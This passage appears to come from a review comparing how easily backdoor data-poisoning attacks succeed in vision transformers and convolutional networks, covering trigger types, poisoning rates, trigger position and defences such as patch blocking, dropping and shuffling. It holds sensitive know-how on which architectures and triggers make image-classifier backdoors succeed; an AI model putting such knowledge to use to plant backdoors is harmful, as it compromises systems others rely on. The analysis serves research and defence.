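| ImageNet, Blended | 89.8% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 68.1% | 49.0% | 49.1% | 47.9% |

Here the ViT is no more vulnerable to patches than the convolutional networks (including DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers). On CIFAR-100, the blended trigger worked about twice as often in the ViT, the opposite of Yuan's result. Pre-training is the most likely reason. The ViT classified 91.1% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, which it could not have done without pre-training on a larger dataset, while the convolutional networks scored between 72% and 79%. The blended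 poison also lowered the convolutional networks' clean accuracy, from 72.4% to 54.4% in VGG-19, but not the ViT's. On ImageNet, the blended poison did not noticeably lower any network's clean accuracy, and the trigger's success rates were within about six percentage points of each other.

### Few poisoned images and a frozen network

The strongest evidence that transformers are easier to backdoor comes from Subramanya and colleagues, who made the attack harder by using only 600 poisoned images in ImageNet. The table shows averages over their ten pairs of source and target classes.

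| Network | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.7% | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% | 41.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| ViT-Base | 79.1% | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
| CaiT | 82.3% | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
| PatchConvNet | 82.1% | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
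| ResMLP | 74.8% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |

On average, backdoor attacks succeed most often in ViT-Base and CaiT, the two networks that use self-attention throughout. PatchConvNet, which uses attention only to combine its features at the end, has about the same average as the ResNets, and ResMLP, which has no attention, is the hardest to backdoor. The ranking varies by attack. CaiT's average is high largely because of the hidden-trigger attack, and WaNet succeeded less often in CaiT than in ResNet-50. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so ten pairs give 500 test images and a standard error of at least two points. The 18-point gap between ViT-Base and ResNet-50 is much larger than that.

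The poisoning rate was 0.05% across the training set, but almost a third of the images with the target label were poisoned. All 600 poisoned images carried that label, and an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images of its own.

The more important detail is which weights the poisoned data could change. Subramanya and colleagues froze each pre-trained network and trained only its final linear layer, for ten epochs. Let φ(x) be the features that the frozen network computes from an image x, and let w_t and w_s be the last layer's weights for the target class and the source class. Adding the trigger turns x into x′ and changes the target's lead over the source by

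(w_t − w_s) · (φ(x′) − φ(x))

Training on the poisoned data can adjust the last layer's weights w but not the feature extractor φ. If the trigger hardly changes the features, weights of ordinary size will not produce a backdoor. The experiment therefore measures how visible and consistent the trigger is in features the network learned from clean images. This matters in practice because many people download a pre-trained network and train only a new last layer. The experiment does not show that a transformer learns backdoors more readily when all its weights can change.

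WaNet succeeded in at least 98% of cases in every network that Doan's team fine-tuned, but in only 13% to 42% of cases with frozen features. The two experiments also used very different poisoning rates, but WaNet's slight warp is the kind of change that a well-trained classifier should ignore until its inner layers have learned to detect it.

In a hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned images have to imitate the features of triggered ones, so a network is easier to poison this way if an attacker can steer its features with small pixel changes. Some of the 27-point gap between ViT-Base and ResNet-50 may therefore reflect sensitivity to adversarial perturbations as well as the visibility of the trigger.

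Differences in accuracy explain little of the ranking. CaiT and PatchConvNet have almost the same clean accuracy, but their average success rates differ by 20 points. ResMLP and ResNet-50 have accuracies within a point of each other, but their success rates differ by 14 points.

Pre-training is harder to rule out. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that the architectures differed in training and augmentation, but argue that comparing only the transformer-style networks avoids most of the problem. CaiT, PatchConvNet and ResMLP come from overlapping groups of researchers who used related training recipes, so the gaps between those three are better evidence about architecture than the gap between ViT-Base and ResNet-50. The three networks still differ in depth, width and how they combine features.

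### Replacing attention with fixed weights

To isolate the effect of attention, Subramanya and colleagues replaced the self-attention layers in a ViT-Small with ResMLP's patch-mixing layers, whose weights stay the same for every image. They kept the class token, position embeddings and normalisation layers. They trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet, then poisoned the last layer as before.

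| ViT-Small | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With self-attention | 78.2% | 69.0% | 56.2% | 27.4% | 50.9% |
| With fixed mixing weights | 72.7% | 54.4% | 37.4% | 20.4% | 37.4% |

The average success rate fell by 13.5 points, to slightly below that of the ResNets. The drop was 15 to 19 points for the two patch triggers and 7 points for WaNet. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that with fixed weights, the few tokens that contain a trigger cannot dominate the features, whereas attention can give those tokens more weight. This fits Gu, Tresp and Qin's finding that an adversarial patch fooled MLP-Mixer, which also has fixed mixing weights, half as often as DeiT-S.

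The replacement also lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points, and a network with poorer features could make the trigger less visible for reasons unrelated to attention. ResNet-18 is partial evidence against this explanation, because it has an even lower accuracy of 66.7% and a higher success rate of 41.3%, but it is a very different network.

Capacity is another confound. A self-attention layer in ViT-Small has four 384 × 384 weight matrices, or about 590,000 weights. ResMLP replaces it with a single linear layer across the tokens, which has 197 × 197 weights, or about 39,000. If the replacement followed that design, the network's twelve blocks would lose about 6.6 million of its 22 million parameters. Training an attention network of the smaller size, or stopping an attention network's training early at 72.7% accuracy, would show how much of the drop comes from attention.

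The absence of attention also explains only part of ResMLP's advantage. The attack success rate was 37.4% for the modified ViT-Small and 26.0% for ResMLP. The remaining 11-point gap is nearly as large as the effect of removing attention. ResMLP also averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token, has no ordinary normalisation layers, and was trained differently. Any of these differences could make a small trigger less visible in the final features.

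The experiment is still the best direct test of attention's role in backdoors. It supports the fairly narrow claim that attention makes triggers, especially patch triggers, easier to detect from a frozen network's output. Testing the broader claim would require training all the weights of the same two networks on poisoned data.

### Residual connections as a rival explanation

BackdoorBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, includes a comparison of five attacks on PreAct-ResNet18 (a ResNet variant), ConvNeXt-Tiny and VGG19. BadNets worked especially well on VGG19, but three attacks whose triggers vary from image to image, including WaNet, generally worked worse there than on the other two networks.

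To trace the backdoor through the layers, the team showed each network a set of images, half of them poisoned, and recorded which images activated each neuron most strongly. A layer's score was the highest share of poisoned images among the top images of any one neuron in that layer. The scores rose and fell with the attack success rates. The scores were fairly stable in PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt, but in VGG19 they varied widely and were sometimes very low even in the last layers.

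VGG19 is the only one of the three without residual connections, the shortcuts that give ResNets their name. With shortcuts, the output after L blocks is

x_L = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1) + … + F_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

where F_l is the computation in block l. A trace of the trigger in x_0 can reach the last layer even if none of the blocks passes it on, whereas in VGG19 every layer has to preserve it. Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections may therefore amplify a backdoor, and they call the observation preliminary.

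Some circumstantial evidence supports this. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier method that erases backdoors by removing shortcuts from a ResNet and fine-tuning it on clean images, although the fine-tuning could account for part of the effect. Subramanya's results also match the pattern. VGG16 was the most vulnerable convolutional network to both patch triggers and the least vulnerable of all seven networks to WaNet. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, VGG-19 had the lowest success rates for Blended and WaNet on CIFAR-100, but on MNIST's handwritten digits, WaNet succeeded 99.3% of the time in VGG-19 and only 56.4% in ResNet-18.

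Even if the hypothesis is right about VGG, it cannot explain a difference between transformers and modern convolutional networks, because ViT, ResNet and ConvNeXt all have residual connections. ResMLP has them too, and it was the hardest network to backdoor in Subramanya's study. Removing attention from ViT-Small made it harder to backdoor, even though the modified network kept its residual connections. Wu and colleagues' comparison did not include a transformer, so it offers no direct evidence on how transformers differ from convolutional networks.

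### Networks trained from random weights

Most of these experiments started from published weights, so each architecture kept the effects of its own pre-training. Lee and colleagues matched training more closely on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB by training every network from random weights on the same poisoned data and averaging three runs. They poisoned 5% of the images for WaNet and less than 3% for the other attacks. The table shows six of their attacks and the average of all of them.

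| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | DeiT-Ti, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, GTSRB | DeiT-Ti, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| SIG | 87.7% | 95.4% | 57.2% | 85.0% |
| WaNet | 94.5% | 27.4% | 74.1% | 14.4% |
| TaCT | 100% | 24.4% | 99.8% | 10.4% |
| ISSBA | 99.9% | 1.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all attacks | 91.5% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 63.4% |

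On both datasets, the convolutional network, a ResNet, was easier to backdoor on average. Simple triggers worked equally well in both networks, and the gap comes mainly from subtler attacks. WaNet warps the image, ISSBA adds a faint pattern that differs for every image, and TaCT uses a trigger that is meant to work only on images of certain classes. On CIFAR-10, these three and one clean-label attack account for nearly 90% of the total gap.

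A likely explanation is that convolution's built-in assumptions reduce the amount of data needed to learn a trigger, as they do for ordinary objects. DeiT-Ti also learned the clean task less well, reaching 91.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 94.9% for ResNet-18. If lack of data was the problem, pre-training should remove the difference between the two networks. That fits Doan's results, in which WaNet succeeded almost every time in each of the five pre-trained networks.

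This is probably the clearest effect of inductive bias on backdoors, and it is evidence against the idea that weaker bias makes transformers more vulnerable. But the experiments used small images and small networks. DeiT-Ti has about half as many parameters as ResNet-18, and the training settings may have suited the ResNet better. The result for any one attack can also depend heavily on the dataset. ISSBA succeeded only 1.4% of the time against DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, but nearly 100% of the time on GTSRB.

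Architecture should matter more for clean-label attacks, because a network can fit the poisoned images without learning the trigger. The gaps are large, but some attacks work better in transformers and others in convolutional networks. SIG, which adds faint stripes to images of the target class, worked better in DeiT-Ti than in ResNet-18. Another clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded in 100% of cases in ResNet-18 and 57.2% in DeiT-Ti. In the 2025 survey, Narcissus had a success rate of 47.2% in ViT-B/16 and 61% to 84% in the convolutional networks, whereas the hidden-trigger attack worked better in ViT-Base than in any convolutional network.

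Narcissus and the hidden-trigger attack both use a network's features to prepare the poison, which should work better if that network resembles the victim model. A difference in attack success between two victim models can therefore reflect how well the attack transfers to each one rather than how easily each one learns a backdoor.

### State-space models

Attention is not the only way to combine distant patches with weights that depend on the image. A state-space model reads the tokens one after another and carries information forward in a hidden state h:

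h_i = A h_{i−1} + B x_i, y_i = C h_i

Here x_i is the input for token i and y_i is the output. In Mamba, the version used for images, A, B and C in effect vary with the input, so what the model retains depends on the input too. Vim is a vision network that replaces self-attention with Mamba blocks and scans the patches in both directions. MambaOut removes the state-space part of the Mamba block and keeps the rest, a convolution whose output is multiplied by a learned gate.

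Comparing Vim with MambaOut therefore resembles Subramanya's attention experiment. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on poisoned ImageNet data. BadNets then succeeded 99.2% of the time in Vim and 35.3% in MambaOut, while the blended trigger succeeded 86.4% of the time in Vim and 73.3% in MambaOut. Insufficient training does not explain MambaOut's lower rates, because it was fine-tuned for ten epochs and Vim for only three. The researchers attribute the difference to Vim's state-space component, which links each patch to those before it and may also link a trigger to the target label.

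Their other results make this explanation less convincing. When they trained the networks from random weights, BadNets succeeded more often in Vim on CIFAR-10 (54.9%, against 2.5% in MambaOut) but more often in MambaOut on GTSRB (60.4%, against 48.5% in Vim). The two networks also differ in more than the part under test. MambaOut follows ConvNeXt's overall layout, with a grid that shrinks from stage to stage, while Vim keeps a constant grid and a class token, like ViT. A trigger that repeats a small pixel pattern in every patch succeeded in about 98% of cases in both networks, so MambaOut is not resistant to backdoors in general.

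On CIFAR-10, backdoors had an average success rate of 43.0% against MambaOut and 91.5% against ResNet-18, though both are convolutional networks. That 48-point gap is much larger than the 29-point gap between ResNet-18 and DeiT-Ti, a vision transformer. MambaOut had the lowest average success rate of the four networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It was the least accurate of the four on CIFAR-10 but the most accurate on ImageNet, so poor learning of the clean task cannot fully explain its low success rates.

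### Poisoning rate, model size and pre-training

Zhu and colleagues' results for undefended ViTs show how misleading a single poisoning rate can be. They fine-tuned three sizes of ViT on ImageNet with BadNets poison:

| Poisoning rate | ViT-Ti/16 | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19% | 0.15% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 97.3% |

At 1%, the attack failed completely in the two smaller models and almost always worked in the largest, but at 10% it worked equally often in all three. Testing only at 1% would show a 97-point gap between networks that differ only in size, nearly as wide as the largest gap between a transformer and a convolutional network in the studies above.

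The figures also look inconsistent with Subramanya's 69% success rate on ViT-Small at a poisoning rate of only 0.05%. How the poisoned images were distributed probably explains much of the difference. Subramanya's 600 poisoned images linked one source class to one target class, and the test used only images from that source class. Zhu and colleagues chose the images to poison at random, so the network had to learn a rule that holds for images of every kind.

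A fairer comparison would measure how many poisoned images each architecture needs to reach, say, a 50% success rate. Wu and colleagues benchmarked four networks, including ViT-B/16, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, but left ViT-B/16 out of their analysis of architecture. They also found that success can vary considerably with the choice of images to poison, especially at low poisoning rates. Repeated runs are therefore most important at these low rates, where differences between architectures are easiest to see.

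Pre-training can make a trigger stand out before the network has seen any poisoned data. Zhu and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR-10 images in two copies of ResNet-18, one pre-trained on ImageNet and one randomly initialised. Images with a BadNets trigger formed a fairly separate cluster in the pre-trained copy but were mixed in with the clean images in the other. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, so some of transformers' apparent sensitivity to triggers could come from the larger datasets on which they usually train.

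The type of pre-training may also matter. *BadRes* (2022) reports that a blended trigger was more effective than a BadNets patch against BEiT, a ViT pre-trained to fill in masked patches of an image. The paper attributes this to the masking, which would train the network not to rely on any one patch, while a trigger spread over the whole image survives masking. Doan's ViT, which was pre-trained differently, did not show this resistance to patches, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm the explanation.

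Augmentation during the poisoned training can have a similar effect. Neural networks usually learn a trigger faster than the real classes, but Wu and colleagues found that BadNets was sometimes an exception. They suggest that random changes to the training images disrupt its small patch trigger. DeiT's standard recipe erases rectangles and splices images together, which would remove or cover a patch more often than the simple cropping and flipping typical for ResNets. If each network trains on poisoned data with its own usual recipe, the transformer could appear more resistant to patch backdoors than its architecture alone makes it.

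## Whether a backdoor trigger works when it is moved

Most backdoor experiments put the trigger in the same place during training and testing. An attacker who sticks a mark on a real object cannot control exactly where it will appear in a photograph, so it matters whether a trigger learned in one place still works in another. Experiments have mostly found that a moved trigger is more likely to work in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network, although translation equivariance suggests the opposite. However, the most detailed comparison changed several things besides the architecture.

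### The prediction from translation equivariance

Let x ⊕_p t be a photograph x with a trigger t pasted at position p, and let T_v move an image by v. Moving the trigger across the photograph gives the same picture as moving the photograph the other way beneath the trigger and then moving everything back:

x ⊕_{p+v} t = T_v[(T_{−v} x) ⊕_p t]

Suppose a convolutional network has exactly equivariant layers and averages its last feature map over all positions. It then gives the same answer for a photograph and a shifted copy, so its answer for the moved trigger equals its answer for (T_{−v} x) ⊕_p t, which is a shifted photograph with the trigger in its original place. A backdoor that works on nearly every photograph at p should then work equally well at p + v. *TrojViT* (2022) states this prediction as fact, describing backdoor attacks on convolutional networks as "not sensitive to the position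 of triggers".

In a ViT, a trigger with pixel values t that fills patch p enters the first layer as Et + e_p, where E is the embedding matrix and e_p is the position embedding. In patch q it enters as Et + e_q. The network can learn to react to Et only in combination with e_p. If the trigger is always at p in the poisoned data, no poisoned example trains the network against this. Without position embeddings, the argument for convolutional networks would also apply to ViTs, with two patches swapped instead of the image shifted. It would cover only moves by whole patches because, as *Harmformer* (2024) explains, attention's insensitivity to order applies to patches, not pixels.

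### The April 2026 comparison

Liu and colleagues found the opposite in *PASTA*. They trained each network with a trigger in one place, tested the trigger in many places and averaged the attack success rates. A solid trigger replaced the pixels beneath it, while a faint one added a small change to them.

| Network and dataset | Trigger | Learned at | Tested at | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
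| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 3 by 3 pixels, faint or solid | Centre or top-left corner | 900 positions, one pixel apart | About 10% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 3 by 3, solid | Top-left corner | First 10 one-pixel steps | 5.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 9 by 9, solid | Top-left corner | First 30 one-pixel steps | 7.5% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 16 by 16, faint | Centre | All 196 patches | 79.8% |
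| ViT, ImageNet | 16 by 16, solid | Centre | All 196 patches | 99.3% |

In both convolutional networks, the attack's success rate dropped sharply once the trigger was a few pixels from its original place. The small network's 10% success rate may mean the trigger had no effect, because with ten classes, a network that ignored the trigger would still assign about 10% of images to the target class if the test included images from that class.

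Both of the ViT's centre-trained triggers were much less effective in the four corner patches than elsewhere. This weakness was limited for the solid trigger, which averaged 99.3% success over 196 patches and so must have succeeded at least 65% of the time in the corners. A faint trigger learned in the top-left corner worked well only in the same row and column.

Liu and colleagues attribute the ViT's tolerance to self-attention, which can gather information from any patch. The shared embedding matrix is at least as important, because it maps the trigger to the same Et in every patch. The row-and-column pattern suggests that position embeddings limit how well a trigger works after it is moved, because trained ViTs have similar position embeddings for patches in the same row or column.

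### Differences besides architecture

The small convolutional network is a poor test of the prediction because it ends in two dense layers. If z_p is the vector of features at position p, a dense layer computes

Σ_p w_p · z_p

with separate weights w_p for every position. Poisoned images with the trigger in one place teach the network to recognise its features only through the weights for that place. When the trigger moves, its features meet other weights, which have never had to respond to it. Average pooling uses the same w everywhere and avoids this problem, so ResNet-18 is the fairer test.

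But the ViT's 80% and 99% come from triggers learned at the centre, while ResNet-18 learned its triggers only in a corner. The ViT also did badly with a faint trigger learned in a corner.

The shifts also differed. The test moved the ViT's trigger only by whole numbers of patches, which leaves Et unchanged. ResNet-18's architecture guarantees matching features only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, and the largest shift tested was 30 pixels. A fair test would also move the ViT's trigger by single pixels, since a one-pixel shift disabled most of Gu, Tresp and Qin's adversarial patches.

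Trigger size is less of a problem for the CIFAR-10 comparison when measured as a share of the image. A 3 by 3 trigger covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image, and a 16 by 16 trigger covers 0.5% of an ImageNet image. The faint triggers also had about the same strength per colour value, with Euclidean lengths of 0.2 over 27 values and 1 over 768 values, or a root mean square of about 0.04. The ResNet-18 triggers, however, covered only 0.02% and 0.16% of the image. Strength mattered within the ViT, where increasing the length of a faint trigger from 0.5 to 4 raised its average success from 67.0% to 98.9%.

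The strongest evidence against a general rule about ViTs comes from another table in the same paper. It includes plain BadNets attacks on a ViT, with a trigger the size of one patch:

| Dataset | Success at the trained position | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 99.8% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.8% | 11.2% |

On ImageNet, the trained position alone accounts for 0.5 points of the 1.2% average success rate, so the trigger succeeded only about 0.7% of the time elsewhere. This backdoor was as tied to its position as those in the convolutional networks. If the trigger was trained near a corner, that may be the reason, and its pattern may matter as well. A ViT can therefore learn a backdoor that works almost everywhere or one that works in a single patch.

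### How padding reveals position

The prediction for convolutional networks also assumes that a filter responds to a pattern in the same way at every position. Padding makes this untrue near the edge of an image, and *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) shows how this lets a network infer position.

Take a single row of n pixels and a filter that copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour:

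y_i = x_{i+1}

A bright pixel at the right end of the row, x_n, appears in the output as y_{n−1}. A bright pixel at the left end, x_1, vanishes because it would appear as y_0, which is outside the output. If the network then takes the maximum over all positions, it gets a large value for the right pixel and zero for the left one. It can therefore distinguish left from right, even though it applies the same filter everywhere and the maximum discards position. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with a single 5 by 5 filter and this kind of pooling, and it perfectly distinguished pictures in the top-left corner from the same pictures in the bottom-right.

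In deep networks, the effect reaches far beyond the edge. When the researchers surrounded the pictures with wider black borders, a ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart 128 pixels from the edge. No pixel in a 224×224 image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so position information can reach the whole image. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, could not tell the locations apart far from the edge.

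Average pooling does not remove information about position either. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed CIFAR-10 images in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. It was 100% accurate on grids of up to 7 by 7 cells, using only the averages of its final feature maps. Shuffling the order of the averages reduced accuracy on the largest grid to 21.4%. The network had evidently learned to encode position in which feature maps were active.

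A convolutional network can therefore learn a rule such as "this square, in this corner", much as a ViT can with position embeddings. If the trigger is in a corner, the network may even learn the zeros beyond the edge as part of the pattern. Moving the trigger inward by a few pixels replaces those zeros with parts of the photograph, which could explain why a small shift makes the trigger so much less effective. These padding experiments did not involve backdoors, though, so they show only that a network could use position in this way.

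### Augmentation and the same-row effect

Training can change how much a trigger depends on its position, even when the architecture stays the same. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) planted a 3 by 3 BadNets trigger in VGG-19 and ResNet-34 using CIFAR-10. Moving the trigger by two or three pixels reduced its success rate from 100% to below 50%. They also flipped test images from left to right, or shrank them by four pixels and randomly padded them back to full size. Both changes move the trigger, and shrinking also makes it slightly smaller. They then repeated the attack with similar random changes to the poisoned images during training.

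| Network and training | No change at test time | Flipped | Shrunk and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, ordinary poisoning | 100% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| VGG-19, poisoned images randomly changed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary poisoning | 100% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-34, poisoned images randomly changed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ResNet-34 pools its features before its final layer, so dense layers cannot be the only reason triggers fail when they move. Success rates after flipping also differ by about 99 percentage points between two copies of the same network, which is more than the gap between Liu's ResNet-18 and ViT. Any comparison of architectures therefore has to control how augmentation moves the trigger during training.

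In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19 with a BadNets trigger in the middle or one of the four corners, then tested the trigger in all five places. On CIFAR-10, a moved trigger tended to keep working if it stayed in the same row. For example, a backdoor learned in the top-left corner also responded to a trigger in the top-right corner, but not to one in either bottom corner. Moved triggers generally worked better at higher poisoning rates. The same-row pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100.

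Random horizontal flipping could produce the same-row effect on CIFAR-10. If training flips a poisoned image after the trigger is added, a top-left trigger becomes a top-right one, and the network learns both. Li's results show that flips during training can do this. However, Wu and colleagues do not give a cause, and flipping alone would not explain why the effect was absent on CIFAR-100. The effect also contradicts the simplest version of the prediction, since exact equivariance would make the trigger work equally well in the top and bottom corners.

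### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would start from two networks that differ in little except attention. ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, the pair that Singh and colleagues compared after adversarial training, suit this purpose. Both should average their final features, so that a class token does not add another difference. Each would come in two versions, one with its usual source of position information and one without:

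| | Position information | No position information |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | ViT-S with position embeddings | ViT-S without them |
| Convolution | ConvNeXt-S with zero padding | ConvNeXt-S with circular padding |

Circular padding fills the space beyond each edge with pixels from the opposite edge, so every position gets equal treatment. Removing the padding is a riskier control, because researchers disagree about its effect. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, found that a network without padding cannot encode position. Kayhan and van Gemert's analysis suggests that removing padding makes position easier to exploit, because filters then cover the border pixels even less often.

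The researchers would need to train the ViT without position embeddings from the start. In *SEIS* (2026), removing the embeddings from a trained ViT lowered its equivariance score from 0.56 to 0.47, and shuffling them or replacing them with noise had nearly the same effect. The trained network had come to rely on its position embeddings, so removing them damages it and does not show how a network without them would have learned.

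All four networks should train on the same clean and poisoned images, with the same trigger and no augmentation that moves it. Separate runs would place the trigger at the centre, at an edge and in a corner, and a further set would add random flips and shifts. At test time, the trigger should move both by single pixels and by whole patches. If S(v) is the success rate after a shift of v, a suitable score is

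R(v) = (S(v) − b) / (S(0) − b)

where b is the share of the same images that the network assigns to the target class without a trigger. The score is 1 if the trigger works as well as before and 0 if it has no effect. Leaving out images that already belong to the target class would remove the ambiguity in the CIFAR-10 result.

If position information ties triggers to one place, both networks without it should score near 1 for whole-patch shifts. If attention itself helps a moved trigger work, the ordinary ViT should outscore the ordinary ConvNeXt even when both learned the trigger in the same place. A large drop for one-pixel shifts in all four networks would suggest that the patch grid is the cause. Adding two ResNet-18s, one with average pooling and one with a dense layer instead, would show how much of the small network's failure came from its dense layers.

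A second pair of networks could test whether equivariance to single-pixel shifts helps a trigger work when it is moved. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) modified the transformer XCiT to suppress aliasing and remove position encodings. After random whole-pixel shifts, the small version kept its prediction for 99.5% of images, compared with 91.4% for the original. Their accuracy was almost the same (81.8% and 82.0%). If exact equivariance lets a trigger work in new positions, moving the trigger should weaken the backdoor less in the modified network.

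Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, ran part of such an experiment. They trained convolutional networks and ViTs with the same trigger, a 4 by 4 white square in the bottom-right corner, and then tested it at every position. The trigger carried over to the same spot in other patches much better in the ViTs than in the convolutional networks. This supports Liu's finding, with the same trigger in both architectures and finer shifts, and the regular spacing of the positions where the trigger worked suggests that the shared patch embedding is at least partly responsible. But Deng and Zhou did not vary padding or position embeddings separately, so their comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention. They also found that success rates varied between training runs when they placed triggers at different points within a patch, so a full experiment would need several runs for each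 position.

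## Whether backdoors are easier to find and remove in vision transformers

A ViT could be easier to backdoor than a convolutional network and still be easier to defend. The experiment that replaced attention with fixed weights suggested that attention makes patch triggers easier to learn. But a trigger that captures attention also changes the attention weights, which a defender can inspect.

### Covering the most influential part of the image

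Subramanya and colleagues tried to locate triggers with explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a network's prediction. They added up the estimates within small windows of the image, blacked out the window with the highest total, and ran the network again. If the black square covers the trigger, the network should predict the image's true class. They used the hidden-trigger attack and again poisoned only the last layer. The table also gives accuracy on clean images of the source class, because the defence blacks out part of those too.

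| Network | Attack success, before | After blocking | Source-class accuracy, before | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.4% | 58.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 74.0% | 60.6% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
| PatchConvNet | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 76.4% |

Before blocking, the attack worked much more often on ViT-Base than on ResNet-50, but after blocking it worked less than half as often on ViT-Base as on ResNet-50.

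However, Subramanya and colleagues tested the two families differently. For the convolutional networks, they used Grad-CAM, which weights the final feature maps by their gradients and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For the transformers, they used GradRollOut, which combines the attention weights of all layers. ResNet-50's final map has only 7 by 7 positions, while ViT-Base has a grid of 14 by 14 patches. The failure on convolutional networks may therefore be due to Grad-CAM rather than the networks. Earlier researchers had used explanation maps to find BadNets triggers in convolutional networks, so at least some triggers can be found there. A fairer test would slide a black square across the image and record how the score of the target class changes. This works the same way on any network, including ResMLP, which was the hardest to backdoor and for which Subramanya and colleagues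 knew of no reliable explanation method.

Blocking worked about as well on PatchConvNet, which has attention only at the end, as it did on ViT-Base. The defense therefore does not seem to require attention throughout the network.

Black squares from 10 to 70 pixels wide all reduced the attack's success, and the best size was 30 pixels, the size of the trigger. Blocking did little against WaNet, which leaves no single region to cover. It lowered WaNet's success rate on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%, while blacking out a random region lowered it to 39.6%. With about 500 test images, the difference between 36.0% and 39.6% could be chance.

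The researchers also trained ViT-Base with the most influential tokens missing. The hidden-trigger attack then succeeded 42.0% of the time before blocking and 8.0% after. Source-class accuracy before blocking rose to 88.3%. An average over ten pairs of classes with 50 images each would be a multiple of 0.2%, which 88.3% is not, so this version may have been tested on a different set of images from the others.

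### Dropping and shuffling patches

Doan and colleagues avoided the problem of different explanation methods by altering the image in the same way for every network. Their defence has two operations, each of which starts by dividing the image into a grid of squares. PatchDrop removes some squares at random, and PatchShuffle puts all the squares in a random order. The defender repeats each operation T times and counts how often the predicted class changes:

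F_drop(x) = number of the T trials in which dropping squares changes the prediction for x

F_shuffle(x) = number of the T trials in which shuffling squares changes it

PatchDrop detects patch triggers by dropping random squares of an image and checking whether the prediction changes. Suppose the trigger fills one square of an 8 by 8 grid and the defender drops six squares at a time. Each trial has about a 9% chance of removing the trigger, and 20 trials have an 86% chance of removing it at least once. When the trigger is removed, the prediction should return to the true class. A ViT rarely changes its prediction for a clean image with a few squares missing, so even a few changes are suspicious.

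PatchShuffle exposes whole-image triggers, and the suspicious images are instead those whose predictions hardly change. Shuffling destroys the outlines of objects, so predictions for clean images change often. A blended trigger leaves some of its pattern in every square, so the ViT still recognises it after the squares have moved.

The defender sets the two thresholds using fewer than 1,000 clean images. The method flags an image if F_drop is above the 90th percentile for those images or F_shuffle is below the 10th, so the defender does not need to know which type of trigger to expect.

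Both tests gave a weaker signal in convolutional networks. When squares were dropped, these networks changed their predictions for clean images much more often than the ViT did, and their patch backdoors survived better. Doan and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks and their backdoors depend on smaller regions of the image. Under shuffling, the gap between clean accuracy and attack success was also smaller than in the ViT.

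The next table gives the share of triggered images the method detected, followed by the share of clean images it wrongly flagged. ReFool is a whole-image attack that blends in a faint reflection.

| Attack and dataset | ViT | DeiT | ResNet-18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% / 0.5% | 91.9% / 3.8% | 88.8% / 10.7% | 90.0% / 12.3% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 94.9% / 1.2% | 93.6% / 2.3% | 93.8% / 10.0% | 93.9% / 7.1% |
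| BadNets, TinyImageNet | 95.8% / 35.3% | 95.8% / 35.3% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.6% / 57.4% |
| ReFool, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 16.8% | 66.8% / 18.5% | 48.9% / 10.7% | 79.1% / 33.1% |
| ReFool, GTSRB | 84.1% / 4.4% | 83.6% / 6.4% | 80.2% / 3.4% | 83.3% / 7.9% |
| ReFool, TinyImageNet | 90.9% / 12.3% | 85.3% / 15.0% | 12.0% / 4.0% | 5.1% / 1.1% |

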